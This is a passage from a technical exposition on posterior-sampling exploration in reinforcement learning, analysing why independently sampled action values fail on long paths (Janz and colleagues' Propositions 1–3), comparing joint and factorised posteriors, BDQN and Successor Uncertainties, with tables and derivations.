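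Updating the posteriors is awkward because the agent observes only one reward and one next state, never a whole return. Dearden and colleagues used the agent's current belief about the return from the next state in place of the unobserved part. Their simpler rule, moment updating, treats the result as an observation of the return. Uncertainty about the next state's value is then counted as randomness in the return, when it should make the agent less sure of the mean. As a result, the agent becomes confident too quickly and can settle on a poor policy. Their other rule, mixture updating, averages over the possible returns, which is more cautious but requires numerical integration. Under either rule, the posterior for an action depends on the posterior for the next state, but the agent samples the two independently.

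To choose an action, the agent can use Q-value sampling, which Wyatt proposed for bandit problems. The agent draws one value for each action available in the current state, takes the action with the highest draw, and draws again at the next step. In a bandit problem, this is ordinary Thompson sampling.

Dearden and colleagues pointed out a drawback of this rule, which is that the probability of choosing an action depends only on how likely it is to be the best, regardless of how much better it might be. Their alternative, myopic value of perfect information (myopic-VPI), adds a bonus to the mean of each action. The bonus is the expected gain from learning the action's exact value, which is positive only if that knowledge could change the agent's choice. They tested both rules on a chain of states with unreliable actions, a pair of loops, and a maze of 264 states in which the agent collects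 flags. The table gives the total reward in the second half of each run, averaged over ten runs.

| Exploration method | Chain | Loops | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking action, with some random choices | 1,611 | 198 | 161 |
| Q-value sampling, moment updating | 1,894 | 263 | 176 |
| Q-value sampling, mixture updating | 1,307 | 237 | 122 |
| Myopic-VPI, moment updating | 2,234 | 340 | 660 |
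| Myopic-VPI, mixture updating | 2,417 | 340 | 1,100 |

In the maze, Q-value sampling did about as well as taking occasional random actions, while myopic-VPI collected several times as much reward. Both rules used the same kind of independent posteriors. The results varied a lot between runs, and the experiment was not designed to test independence. Still, the running example suggests an explanation.

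Suppose the agent has the correct marginal for each action value in the tree. Both actions have mean value zero in every state, but only the value of UP is uncertain. A myopic-VPI agent would therefore give a bonus only to UP, about 0.4 times the standard deviation of its value, and would move UP three times in its first episode. The agent can thus explore here with separate posteriors, but drawing from them independently impairs exploration.

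Dearden and colleagues also proved that Q-value sampling with moment updating eventually converges to an optimal policy, but their theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

### Separate noise for each action

The agent of O'Donoghue and colleagues uses nearly the same selection rule. In state $s$ it chooses

$$a = \arg\max_b \Big(\bar Q(s,b) + \zeta_b \sqrt{u(s,b)}\Big),$$

where $u$ is the solution of the uncertainty Bellman equation and each $\zeta_b$ is a separate draw from a standard normal distribution. In the deep-learning version, the agent draws new noise for every action at every step.

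In the running example, all the means are zero and $u$ is zero for DOWN, so the agent chooses UP exactly when the noise term for UP is positive, which happens half the time. The size of $u$ for UP makes no difference, so an agent that used the exact variances instead of the looser 2018 bound would choose UP just as often.

### At most one half per action

Proposition 1 of Janz and colleagues generalises this observation. It applies to an agent that acts greedily on a sampled Q-function, under three conditions:

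1. The values of different state-action pairs are independent.
2. The distribution of each value is symmetric.
3. Within each state $s$, the distributions for all actions have the same centre, $c_s$.

The agent then carries out any given sequence of $L$ actions with probability at most $2^{-L}$. This bound holds for any variances, even if the centres differ from state to state.

The proof starts with one action $a$ in one state $s$. Let $A$ be the event that the sampled value of $a$ is higher than that of every other action in the state, and let $B$ be the event that it is lower than that of every other action. Now reflect all the values in this state about $c_s$, replacing each value $q$ with $2c_s - q$. Because the values are independent and each is symmetric about $c_s$, the reflected values have the same joint distribution as the originals. But the reflection turns every draw in $A$ into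 a draw in $B$, and the reverse. The two events are therefore equally likely. They cannot both happen, so

$$\Pr(A) + \Pr(B) \le 1 \quad\text{and hence}\quad \Pr(A) \le \tfrac12.$$

In a sequence of $L$ actions in $L$ different states, the choice in each state depends only on the values in that state, which are independent of the values elsewhere. The probability that the greedy policy includes all $L$ actions is therefore a product of $L$ factors, none larger than one half. If transitions are random, the agent may not reach all the states, so the probability that it takes all $L$ actions can be even lower.

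With two actions and no ties, each action is chosen half the time, whatever the variances. With more actions, the variances matter, but they cannot raise any action's probability of being chosen above one half. If ten actions have identical distributions, each has the highest sampled value in a tenth of the draws. If one of them has a much wider distribution than the rest, its value is the highest in almost half of the draws and the lowest in almost half. Widening that distribution further raises both probabilities equally.

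For $L = 10$ the limit is 1 in 1,024, so the agent needs at least 1,024 episodes on average to complete the sequence. For $L = 20$ it needs at least 1,048,576. Over 1,000 episodes, an agent that reaches the limit has about a 62% chance of completing the shorter sequence at least once and about a 0.1% chance of completing the longer one. With two actions per state, an agent that chooses uniformly at random has the same chances.

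These averages apply if the conditions still hold while the agent is failing. The conditions do hold in the running example, because an episode that ends early provides no information about $x$. They can also hold in a tree where every reward is unknown. If the agent's prior means are zero and it observes only zero rewards, its means stay at zero and its variances shrink, but the limit does not depend on the variances.

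### The whole path in the running example

Under the joint posterior, the values of UP in $s_4$, $s_2$ and $s_0$ are $x$, $x/2$ and $x/4$. All three are positive multiples of the same unknown reward, and DOWN is worth zero. The agent therefore prefers UP in all three states if it draws a positive $x$, and DOWN in all three if it draws a negative $x$, so it completes the path with probability 1/2.

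The factorised posterior has the same means and variances, but the signs of the UP values are independent, so all three are positive with probability $1/2 \times 1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/8$.

| What happens in the episode | Joint posterior | Factorised posterior |
|---|---|---|
| DOWN in $s_0$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| UP in $s_0$, then DOWN in $s_2$ | 0 | 1/4 |
| UP in $s_0$ and $s_2$, then DOWN in $s_4$ | 0 | 1/8 |
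| UP in all three states | 1/2 | 1/8 |

Both agents move UP in $s_0$ half the time. In three episodes out of eight, the agent with the factorised posterior starts along the path and then leaves it. Leaving early is already known to earn nothing, so these episodes provide no new information. The agent with the joint posterior never does this, because any sample in which UP has the highest value in $s_0$ also gives UP the highest value in every later state.

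The gap widens quickly in larger trees. With $L$ decision states, the value of UP in the $k$-th state is $x/2^{L-k}$, which is again a positive multiple of $x$. An agent sampling from the joint posterior therefore still completes the path in half of all episodes and discovers the reward after two episodes on average, regardless of $L$. An agent sampling from the factorised posterior completes the path with probability $2^{-L}$ in each episode.

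### Why the agent must keep its draw

Even the correct joint posterior fails if the agent draws from it again at every step. In $s_0$ the agent samples $x$ and moves UP if the sample is positive. It learns nothing new about $x$ on the way to $s_2$ or $s_4$, so in each of these states it samples from the same distribution again, independently of its earlier draws. The agent needs three positive samples in a row, which again has probability 1/8.

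Sampling a new Q-function for each choice removes the dependence between choices in different states. If the posterior is factorised, these choices are already independent, so resampling changes nothing in the tree, where the agent visits each state at most once per episode.

| Probability of completing the path | One draw per episode | A new draw at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Joint posterior | 1/2 | $2^{-L}$ |
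| Factorised posterior | $2^{-L}$ | $2^{-L}$ |

Bayesian Q-learning falls in the bottom right cell. Osband and colleagues, in their work on randomised value functions, say that it does not explore deeply because it resamples at every step. That is correct, but in a problem like the tree, keeping one draw for the whole episode would not have helped unless the agent also had the covariances.

Simulations confirm that redrawing the environment at every step slows learning. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a chain in which the agent starts in the middle, with $N$ states on either side. The agent knows how to move and that exactly one of the two end states gives a reward. If it draws one environment per episode, it walks straight to one end and learns which end has the reward, so it knows the best policy after one episode. If it redraws at every step, it moves left and right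 at random, and the number of episodes it needs grows roughly as $2^N$.

This prior is an extreme case, because the agent has nothing to learn until it reaches an end. The tutorial therefore repeats the simulation with an agent that starts with vague beliefs about all rewards and transitions. Redrawing at every step was less harmful in this version, since the agent could learn from almost any move. Redrawing still did worse than drawing once per episode, and the difference grew with the length of the chain.

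Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, made a similar comparison with neural networks. Their agent's network has several output heads, each of which is a complete Q-function. The standard version picks a head at random and follows it for a whole episode, while a variant called Thompson DQN picks a new head at every step. They ran both for 2,000 episodes on chains of increasing length, with three random seeds each. Only the version that followed one head for the whole episode could learn the longer chains. Since the two agents differ only in how often they pick a head, this is good evidence that a varied set of Q-functions is not enough by itself. Janz and colleagues point out that the task was easier than the binary tree in one respect, because the same action meant "right" in every state.

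### Where the limit applies

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Janz and colleagues doubted that Proposition 1 was relevant to neural networks. The reviewer thought a network was "very unlikely" to produce a factorised distribution, since the values of nearby states should be highly correlated, and asked whether the claim was a direct response to the uncertainty Bellman equation.

The objection is sound for some methods. If an agent samples one set of last-layer weights and uses it in every state, its sampled values are at least partly correlated, and the proof no longer applies. But the proposition applies directly to agents that add separate noise to each action. A network can generalise, so that similar states have similar means and uncertainties, but the agent of O'Donoghue and colleagues draws the noise it adds to these estimates separately for each action and each step. The estimates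 in two states may therefore be almost identical while the sampled deviations from them are unrelated. Janz and colleagues name this agent as an example of the failure.

Another reviewer was surprised that the agent did so badly on the tree, and did not see how it could fail with high constants. If all actions in a state have the same mean, higher constants do not help, because multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor does not change which sampled value is the highest.

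Equal means is the condition that learning is most likely to violate. Suppose a state has two actions with normally distributed values. If the correct action's mean is higher by $\delta$, and the difference between the two sampled values has standard deviation $\sigma$, the agent chooses correctly with probability $\Phi(\delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table shows the implications for a whole sequence if the advantage is the same in every state.

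| Advantage of the correct action | One action | 10 actions | 20 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| One standard deviation | 84% | 18% | 3% |
| Two standard deviations | 98% | 79% | 63% |

An agent with independent noise can therefore repeat a long sequence reliably once it has found the reward and its updates have raised the means along the path. Finding the reward for the first time is harder, because the means do not yet favour the correct actions. Optimistic starting values, set higher than any achievable return, are one way to break the symmetry between actions before then. Small penalties along the correct path also break the symmetry, but they lower the mean of the correct action, so the probability of choosing it falls below one half.

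The proof also needs the $L$ states to be different. Suppose a stuck door opens with probability 1/10 each time the agent pushes it, and the agent can push or wait. If the agent keeps one draw for the whole episode, it either pushes every time or never pushes. If the door stays shut for ten steps, the agent therefore pushes all ten times with probability 1/2, even if its posterior is factorised. If it redraws at every step, that probability is 1/1,024. Keeping one draw can therefore help a factorised agent when it returns to the same state.

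Ties are a smaller complication. The proof limits the probability that an action is strictly the best, so the tie-breaking rule matters if two actions can have exactly equal values. An agent that always takes the first of several tied actions could choose it every time, but the limit holds again if the agent breaks ties at random.

Finally, the proposition concerns one given sequence. Only one sequence in the binary tree leads to the reward, but many problems have several such sequences, and their probabilities add up. A thousand different sequences of twenty actions could together have a probability of up to about 1 in 1,000.

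These exceptions help explain how an agent with independent noise could do well on Atari games. Osband and colleagues noted in 2016 that small rewards in many of these games always indicate part of an optimal policy, so the learned means can begin to favour the right actions early in training. O'Donoghue and colleagues also scaled their noise by a small factor, so the learned means probably determined most choices. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, a player can usually reach the next reward by many slightly different sequences of moves. The agent's progress there is consistent with Proposition 1 and does not show that independent noise can find a reward at the end of a single long path.

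## Which correlations posterior sampling needs

A posterior-sampling agent uses a sampled Q-function only to find the highest-valued action in each state. Two models can therefore differ in every mean, variance and covariance and still produce the same behaviour. To separate values from behaviour, Janz and colleagues define two properties. Propagation of uncertainty concerns the values, and policy matching concerns the policies the agent derives from them.

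### Two definitions

Let $\hat T$ be an environment drawn from the agent's belief, and let $F^\pi(\hat T)$ be the complete Q-function of the reference policy $\pi$ in that environment. A model is any distribution from which the agent draws its Q-functions $\hat Q$. The model propagates uncertainty if, for every state-action pair and for $p = 1, 2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s,a)^p\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[F^\pi(\hat T)(s,a)^p\big].$$

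With $p = 1$, the equation requires the means to be equal, and adding $p = 2$ requires the variances to be equal too. Each equation contains only one state-action pair, so the definition does not constrain how two values vary together.

Now let $G(Q)$ be the greedy policy for $Q$, that is, a complete list of choices with one action for each state. The model matches the posterior sampling policy if

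$$G(\hat Q) \quad\text{and}\quad G\big(F^\pi(\hat T)\big) \quad\text{have the same distribution.}$$

This condition applies to the whole list at once. In the running example, it requires UP in all three decision states with probability 1/2 and DOWN in all three with probability 1/2. Four models of that example show that each property can hold without the other.

| Model | Variance of UP in $s_4$, $s_2$, $s_0$ | Probability of UP in all three | Propagates uncertainty | Matches the policy |
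|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint posterior | $v$, $v/4$, $v/16$ | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Factorised posterior, exact variances | $v$, $v/4$, $v/16$ | 1/8 | Yes | No |
| Joint posterior, every value doubled | $4v$, $v$, $v/4$ | 1/2 | No | Yes |
| Factorised posterior, 2018 variances | $v$, $v/2$, $v/4$ | 1/8 | No | No |

According to Janz and colleagues, O'Donoghue and colleagues hold that effective exploration requires propagating uncertainty. Janz and colleagues agree that propagation is desirable for an optimistic agent, but argue that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for posterior sampling.

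### A gap in the proof of Proposition 2

Proposition 2 of Janz and colleagues generalizes the second half of this claim. For any belief over environments and any reference policy, some model matches the posterior sampling policy without propagating uncertainty, provided that at least one action value has positive variance. The proposition is true, but the proof in their appendix does not establish it.

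The proof starts from the probability $p_{sa}$ that the sampled policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. It then uses the Gumbel trick, a standard way to turn probabilities into random scores. For every state-action pair, draw an independent number $g_{sa}$ from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, and set

$$\hat Q(s,a) = g_{sa} + \log p_{sa}.$$

The highest score in state $s$ then belongs to action $a$ with probability exactly $p_{sa}$. With two actions, this follows because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables has the distribution function $1/(1+e^{-x})$:

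$$\Pr\big(g_1 + \log p_1 > g_2 + \log p_2\big) = \frac{1}{1 + p_2/p_1} = p_1.$$

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number $b$ changes their variances without changing the choices, so for some $b$ at least one value has the wrong variance.

The claim that correct action probabilities in each state are enough for a match holds only if the sampled policy's choices in different states are independent. In the running example, UP has probability 1/2 in every state, so the Gumbel model completes the path with probability 1/8. The construction has lost the dependence between states that distinguishes the joint posterior from the factorised one.

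The appendix describes $p_{sa}$ in terms of the actions the agent takes in a state, which allows a more charitable reading where only episodes that reach the state count. UP then has probability 1 in $s_2$ and $s_4$, since the agent gets there only when it has drawn a positive $x$, and the model completes the path half the time. Its policies are still wrong, because half of them combine DOWN in $s_0$ with UP in the later states, which never happens under the joint posterior.

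In other problems the agent's behaviour is also wrong. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and either button in the first room leads to the second. The agent knows that one colour gives a reward of 1 in both rooms and the other gives 0, but it doesn't know which. If it acts on a draw from the joint posterior, it always presses the same colour in both rooms. If it follows the Gumbel model, it presses different colours in half of all episodes, on either reading of $p_{sa}$.

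A simpler construction avoids the problem by drawing a Q-function from the exact distribution and multiplying all its values by the same positive constant $c \neq 1$. This preserves the order of the actions in every state, including any ties, so each draw yields the same greedy policy as before. The distribution over whole policies, including all the dependence between states, is therefore unchanged. However, every variance is multiplied by $c^2$, and at least one was positive, so the model no longer propagates uncertainty. Adding 1 to every value also works. It changes the means rather than the variances, so it does not need the assumption of a positive variance.

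### Correlated values and correlated preferences

Adding a constant is a special case of something more useful. The agent could add a different random number in each state, as long as it added the same number to every action there, and its greedy policy would not change. Only the differences between actions in the same state matter. With two actions, the policy depends on the signs of

$$D_s = \hat Q(s, \text{UP}) - \hat Q(s, \text{DOWN}).$$

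Correlations between action values can be a very poor guide to how often the agent completes the path. In the running example, adding one normally distributed number, with variance $99v$, to all six values in each draw from the factorised posterior raises the pairwise correlations between the three UP values above 0.99. But the number cancels out of every $D_s$, so the agent still completes the path with probability 1/8. With the joint posterior, adding separate noise of variance $99v$ in each state, the same for both actions, lowers the correlations between the UP values below 0.01, but the agent still completes the path half the time.

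This weakens the reviewer's earlier argument that neural networks avoid the limit on independent sampling because nearby states have highly correlated values. Those values may be correlated because of uncertainty about how good the whole region of states is, and that shared uncertainty does not coordinate the agent's choices.

The preferences need not be perfectly correlated, though. Let $Z_0, Z_1, \ldots, Z_L$ be independent standard normal variables, and suppose that the preference in the $i$-th of $L$ states is $D_i = Z_i - Z_0$. Any two preferences then have correlation 1/2. All of them are positive exactly when $Z_0$ is the smallest of the $L+1$ variables, which has probability

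$$\frac{1}{L+1}.$$

For 20 states this probability is 1 in 21, compared with about 1 in a million if the preferences are independent. A moderate correlation of the right sign across the whole path therefore keeps the search short, when it would otherwise take time exponential in the number of states.

### Objections to matching a fixed policy

The same reviewer objected that meeting Janz and colleagues' definition of a perfect match does not amount to matching PSRL. PSRL follows the best policy for each sampled environment, whereas the definition uses the values of one reference policy in all of them.

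In the running example, this does not affect how often the agent completes the path, because both methods complete it when the sampled $x$ is positive. The methods differ in a slightly modified example, where DOWN in $s_0$ gives a known reward of 0.4 and the belief about $x$ has variance 1.

PSRL moves UP in $s_0$ if the sampled $x$ is above 0.4, because it would then continue UP to the end. This happens in 34% of episodes. Under the uniform reference policy, UP in $s_0$ is worth only $x/4$, so an agent that matches perfectly moves UP only if the sampled $x$ is above 1.6, which happens in about 5% of episodes. With ten decision states, this agent's threshold would rise to 204, so in practice it would never move UP in $s_0$, while PSRL would still do so in 34% of episodes.

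Updating the reference policy does not necessarily help. As learning proceeds, Janz and colleagues replace it with the average of the sampled greedy policies. In this example, half of those policies choose UP in $s_2$ and $s_4$, so the average matches the uniform policy there, and UP in $s_0$ is still worth $x/4$. Averaging loses the information that the same draws favour UP in both states. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that a single reference policy may not adequately capture the uncertainty about which policy is greedy, and they expect a better choice to improve their method.

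The reviewer also objected that a match at one moment may not hold after new data. If the agent keeps the exact posterior and doubles each draw afterwards, the match lasts indefinitely. But if it treats the doubled distribution as its belief, its variance for $x$ starts at $4v$ instead of $v$. At first, $x$ is positive in half the draws from either belief. If $v = 1$ and the agent observes a reward of 1 with noise of variance 1, the exact belief becomes normal with mean and variance 1/2, so $x$ is positive in 76% of draws. The inflated belief becomes normal with mean and variance 4/5, so $x$ is positive in 81% of draws.

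Both objections are sound, but neither contradicts the propositions. Proposition 2 establishes only that propagation is not logically required at a given moment, which is not enough to design a learning agent. The reviewer also could not see the purpose of Proposition 2, because the paper's own algorithm propagates uncertainty anyway. The reviewer raised the score to 7 after Janz and colleagues offered to clarify the definitions and propositions.

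*Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) avoids both difficulties by placing beliefs on the optimal Q-function itself. Its likelihood enforces the Bellman optimality equation at each state-action pair in the data. Each draw from the posterior is a candidate for $Q^*$, so no reference policy is necessary. A drawback is that, without further approximation, the computation required grows with the square of the time spent learning. The method also depends on the prior early on, because infinitely many Q-functions usually satisfy the equations for a partly explored environment.

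### Full covariance for each action

Sampling with a full covariance matrix may look like a remedy for independent noise. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018), in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, used one for each action. Their agent, BDQN, is a deep Q-network whose last layer is a Bayesian linear regression, with action values of the form $\phi(s)^\top w_a$ as before. If the columns of $\Phi_a$ are the features of the states in which the agent took $a$, and $y_a$ contains the corresponding bootstrapped targets, the posterior for $w_a$ is normal with

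$$C_a = \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\Phi_a \Phi_a^\top + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} I\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar w_a = \frac{1}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\, C_a \Phi_a y_a,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the prior variance of each weight and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise in the targets. The agent draws one weight vector per action and uses it in every state until the next draw, some fixed number of steps later.

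The values of one action in two states therefore have covariance $\phi(s)^\top C_a\, \phi(s')$, which is usually not zero, so Proposition 1 does not apply. But the draws for different actions are independent, and the covariance depends little on which states the actions lead to. When states share features, an action's values are correlated between states that the network maps to similar features. The posterior is fully factorised, with $C_a$ diagonal, if every state has its own feature.

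In the binary tree, this can be the wrong correlation, because the labels $a_1$ and $a_2$ mean different moves in different states, while similar features make the agent prefer the same label across states. Suppose the agent's preferences for $a_1$ over $a_2$ in two states have mean zero and correlation 0.9. If $a_1$ means UP in both states, the agent chooses UP twice in 43% of draws. If $a_1$ means UP in one state and DOWN in the other, it chooses UP twice in only 7%. The average over the two cases is 25%, the same as for independent preferences.

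Before the first episode, all $2^L$ assignments of the labels are equally likely to the agent, so no prior, however correlated, can complete the path in that episode with an average probability above $2^{-L}$. To do better later, the agent has to use what it learns about transitions to link its preference for UP in $s_0$ with its preference for whichever action moves UP in $s_2$. The matrix $C_a$ contains the features of the states where the agent took $a$ but not of the states that followed. The network could in principle learn features that supply the link, but while every reward is zero, the targets contain little information from which to learn them.

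BDQN does not propagate uncertainty either. It computes the target for each transition from the fixed weights of a target network (a periodically updated copy), not from a posterior sample, so uncertainty about the next state's value never enters the regression. In the running example, with one feature per state, taking UP $n$ times in $s_0$ would shrink the variance of that action's value roughly in proportion to $1/n$, even if the agent had never observed $x$.

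Janz and colleagues ran BDQN on trees of increasing size, with five random seeds and a limit of 5,000 episodes. BDQN did no better than a uniformly random policy, whatever hyperparameters they chose. They write only that the result suggests a problem analogous to Proposition 1. The missing link between successive states is a likely explanation.

Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar had reported much better results on Atari. BDQN outscored a counterpart that occasionally takes random actions on all 15 games in their main comparison, including Amidar, where it scored 5,520 points against 990. However, the scores came from training, when the counterpart was still taking random actions. In Pong, the counterpart scored 18.8 during training but 21, the same as BDQN, once the random actions had almost stopped. Montezuma's Revenge was not among the 15 games. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar also proved a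 regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, up to a logarithmic factor, but it applies to a linear method that samples from an exact posterior, which BDQN only approximates.

### When one weight solves the whole tree

BDQN had also done well in earlier chain problems that look much like the binary tree. Janz and colleagues attributed the difference in results to the action labels. In the chain problems, an action had the same meaning in every state, which they call tied actions, and their Proposition 5 shows how much this helps.

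Suppose $a_1$ always means UP, and the network has a single hidden layer of $d$ neurons whose outputs are always positive, such as sigmoid units. The agent draws its weights from the prior and learns nothing at all. It prefers UP in state $s$ if

$$\phi(s)^\top \Delta > 0, \qquad \Delta = w_{\text{UP}} - w_{\text{DOWN}}.$$

Every component of $\phi(s)$ is positive, so if every component of $\Delta$ is positive too, the agent moves UP in every state. Each component of $\Delta$ is positive with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The agent therefore completes the path with probability at least $2^{-d}$ per episode, and the median number of episodes it needs is at most

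$$-\frac{1}{\log_2(1 - 2^{-d})}.$$

This formula does not depend on the length of the tree. With one neuron, the median is one episode whether the path has ten moves or ten thousand. The neuron's output can vary from state to state, but the sign of one weight difference determines the choice in every state.

The bound weakens quickly as the layer grows, to about 709 episodes for ten neurons, because it counts only draws in which every component of $\Delta$ is positive, though many other draws also succeed. In a wide sigmoid layer with random, zero-mean input weights, the outputs average 1/2 and their mean square is at most 1/2, so the preferences in any two states have a correlation of at least about 1/2. Higher correlations can only raise the probability that all the preferences are positive, so the agent completes a path of $L$ moves with a probability of at least roughly $1/(L+1)$. Units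 that can output zero, such as ReLUs, need a wider layer, because a single ReLU neuron outputs zero in about half of the states and leaves the agent without a preference there.

In a tree with shuffled labels, the one-neuron sigmoid agent would choose the same label everywhere, so it could never complete the path unless UP happened to have the same label in every state. A good result with tied actions is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use its uncertainty about values to coordinate a long plan. Janz and colleagues conclude that such problems generally make poor exploration benchmarks.

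Consistent action labels can be realistic, since pushing a joystick left usually means left, and an agent may reasonably exploit them. But they also let an agent that happens to favor moving right by default do as well on the benchmark as one that uses deep exploration. A 2018 version of the deep-sea grid by Osband and colleagues removes this shortcut by randomly choosing, separately for each cell, which action moves right.

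## Successor features with one shared posterior over rewards

Bayesian Deep Q-Networks lack a reliable link between an action and the states that follow it. Janz and colleagues designed Successor Uncertainties, an agent that builds this link into its model. The agent maintains a posterior only over rewards and computes how much each reward contributes to every action value. Two action values therefore vary together to the extent that they depend on the same unknown rewards.

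### Splitting a value into visits and rewards

Suppose each state-action pair has a vector of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those features:

$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top w.$$

The weights $w$ are the same for all states and actions, so they factor out of the expected total reward:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi_0 + \gamma \phi_1 + \gamma^2 \phi_2 + \cdots\big],$$

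where $\phi_t$ is the feature vector $t$ steps later. The vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ contains the successor features, the expected discounted sum of future feature vectors under the policy. It depends on the transitions and the policy but not on the rewards.

In the simplest case, each pair has its own "one-hot" feature vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The weights are then the mean rewards, and the successor features are expected numbers of visits. Peter Dayan introduced this version in 1993 as the successor representation. Barreto and colleagues later extended it to general features and showed that an agent can reuse successor features in tasks with different rewards but the same transitions, according to *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2023).

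For the tree with $L = 3$ and the uniform reference policy, the successor features of the three UP actions are as follows.

| Action | UP in $s_0$ | DOWN in $s_0$ | UP in $s_2$ | DOWN in $s_2$ | UP in $s_4$ | DOWN in $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP in $s_0$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| UP in $s_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| UP in $s_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each DOWN action ends the episode, so its successor features are a single 1 in its own column.

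Successor features obey a Bellman equation with the feature vector in place of the reward:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\psi^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

An agent can therefore learn successor features from bootstrapped targets, as it would learn action values. Unlike action values, they change with every new transition even if all rewards so far have been zero, so the agent can learn where its actions lead before it finds any reward.

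### One posterior for all action values

The other unknown is $w$. Janz and colleagues estimate it by Bayesian linear regression of observed rewards on features. The prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\theta$, and each observed reward has normal noise of variance $\beta$. After observations $(\phi_i, r_i)$, the posterior for $w$ is normal with covariance and mean

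$$\Sigma_w = \Big(\frac{1}{\theta} I + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_w = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma_w \sum_i \phi_i r_i.$$

Now stack the successor features of all state-action pairs as the rows of a matrix $\Psi$. The vector of all action values is $\Psi w$, and a linear function of a normal vector is normal, so

$$\hat Q \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\Psi \mu_w,\; \Psi \Sigma_w \Psi^\top\big).$$

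The covariance of any two action values is $\psi(s,a)^\top \Sigma_w\, \psi(s',a')$. If the only unknown is the reward $x$ for UP in $s_4$, with variance $v$, the three UP values have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4 on $x$. The formula then gives the covariance matrix of the running example, including the off-diagonal entries that the variance recursions leave out.

The regression resembles the one in Bayesian Deep Q-Networks but differs in two ways. Its targets are rewards instead of bootstrapped values, so Bayes' rule applies to data that are noisy measurements of the quantity being estimated. All actions also share one weight vector, so a draw that raises a distant reward also raises the value of every action that leads to it.

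If the successor features are exact, this model is the distribution of action values implied by a belief over environments in which the rewards are uncertain and the transition probabilities equal their observed frequencies. Successor Uncertainties therefore propagates uncertainty and matches the posterior sampling policy for that belief.

Sampling takes little computation because the agent never computes the large matrix $\Psi \Sigma_w \Psi^\top$. At the start of an episode it draws one vector $w$, keeps it until the end, and in each state picks the action with the largest $\psi(s,a)^\top w$. In the Atari version $d$ is 64, so the agent factorises a 64 × 64 matrix once per episode and then computes each action value as the dot product of two 64-number vectors. However, 64 weights cannot represent independent uncertainty about more than 64 different rewards.

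### How the draws line up along the path

The tree shows how much coordination the shared posterior provides. Suppose the agent knows the transitions but has seen no rewards, and its beliefs about the six rewards are independent with variance 1. Let $D_0$, $D_2$ and $D_4$ be the value of UP minus the value of DOWN in each decision state. Writing $r^U_k$ and $r^D_k$ for the rewards of UP and DOWN in $s_k$,

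$$D_0 = r^U_0 - r^D_0 + \tfrac12\big(r^U_2 + r^D_2\big) + \tfrac14\big(r^U_4 + r^D_4\big),$$

$$D_2 = r^U_2 - r^D_2 + \tfrac12\big(r^U_4 + r^D_4\big), \qquad D_4 = r^U_4 - r^D_4.$$

The variances are 2.625, 2.5 and 2. In the covariance of $D_0$ and $D_2$, the contributions of $r^U_2$ and $r^D_2$ cancel, and only the rewards in $s_4$ are left, which contribute 0.25. The correlation is $0.25/\sqrt{2.625 \times 2.5}$, or about 0.10. $D_4$ is uncorrelated with both. The probability that all three differences are positive is

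$$\frac12\Big(\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin 0.098}{2\pi}\Big) \approx 0.133,$$

compared with 0.125 for independent values. At this point the joint posterior hardly helps.

Its advantage comes from experience. In the next table, we assume that the agent has learned some of the rewards exactly and that those were all zero.

| Rewards the agent knows | Correlation of $D_0$ and $D_2$ | Probability of the full path |
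|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.133 |
| Both in $s_0$ | 0.20 | 0.141 |
| Both in $s_0$ and both in $s_2$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| All except UP in $s_4$ | 1 | 0.5 |

In the third row, all remaining uncertainty lies in $s_4$, so the agent either heads for $s_4$ or stops at once, and no longer turns back halfway. The last row is the example with a single unknown reward. An agent that sampled each value independently would stay at 0.125 however much it learned about the early rewards.

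Proposition 3 of Janz and colleagues generalises this pattern to trees of any length. It assumes one-hot features, exact successor features for the uniform policy, and uniformly random exploration so far. Suppose the agent has visited $s_k$, a decision state after the first, $N$ times. If its sampled policy chooses UP in all earlier states, then it also chooses UP in $s_k$ with probability above one half. The probability that this bound fails shrinks exponentially in $N$.

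The proof rests on one formula. For an earlier decision state $s_j$,

$$\operatorname{cov}(D_j, D_k) = 2^{-(k-j)/2}\,\big(\operatorname{var}\hat Q(s_k,\text{UP}) - \operatorname{var}\hat Q(s_k,\text{DOWN})\big).$$

The uniform policy takes both actions in $s_k$ equally often, so a high value for either one raises the value of UP in $s_j$. A high value for UP in $s_k$ also raises $D_k$, while a high value for DOWN lowers it. The covariance is therefore positive whenever UP is more uncertain than DOWN. UP usually is more uncertain, because it leads to further rewards while DOWN ends the episode. As long as every observed reward is zero, the differences have mean zero, and a positive covariance with each earlier difference is enough to raise the conditional probability above one half.

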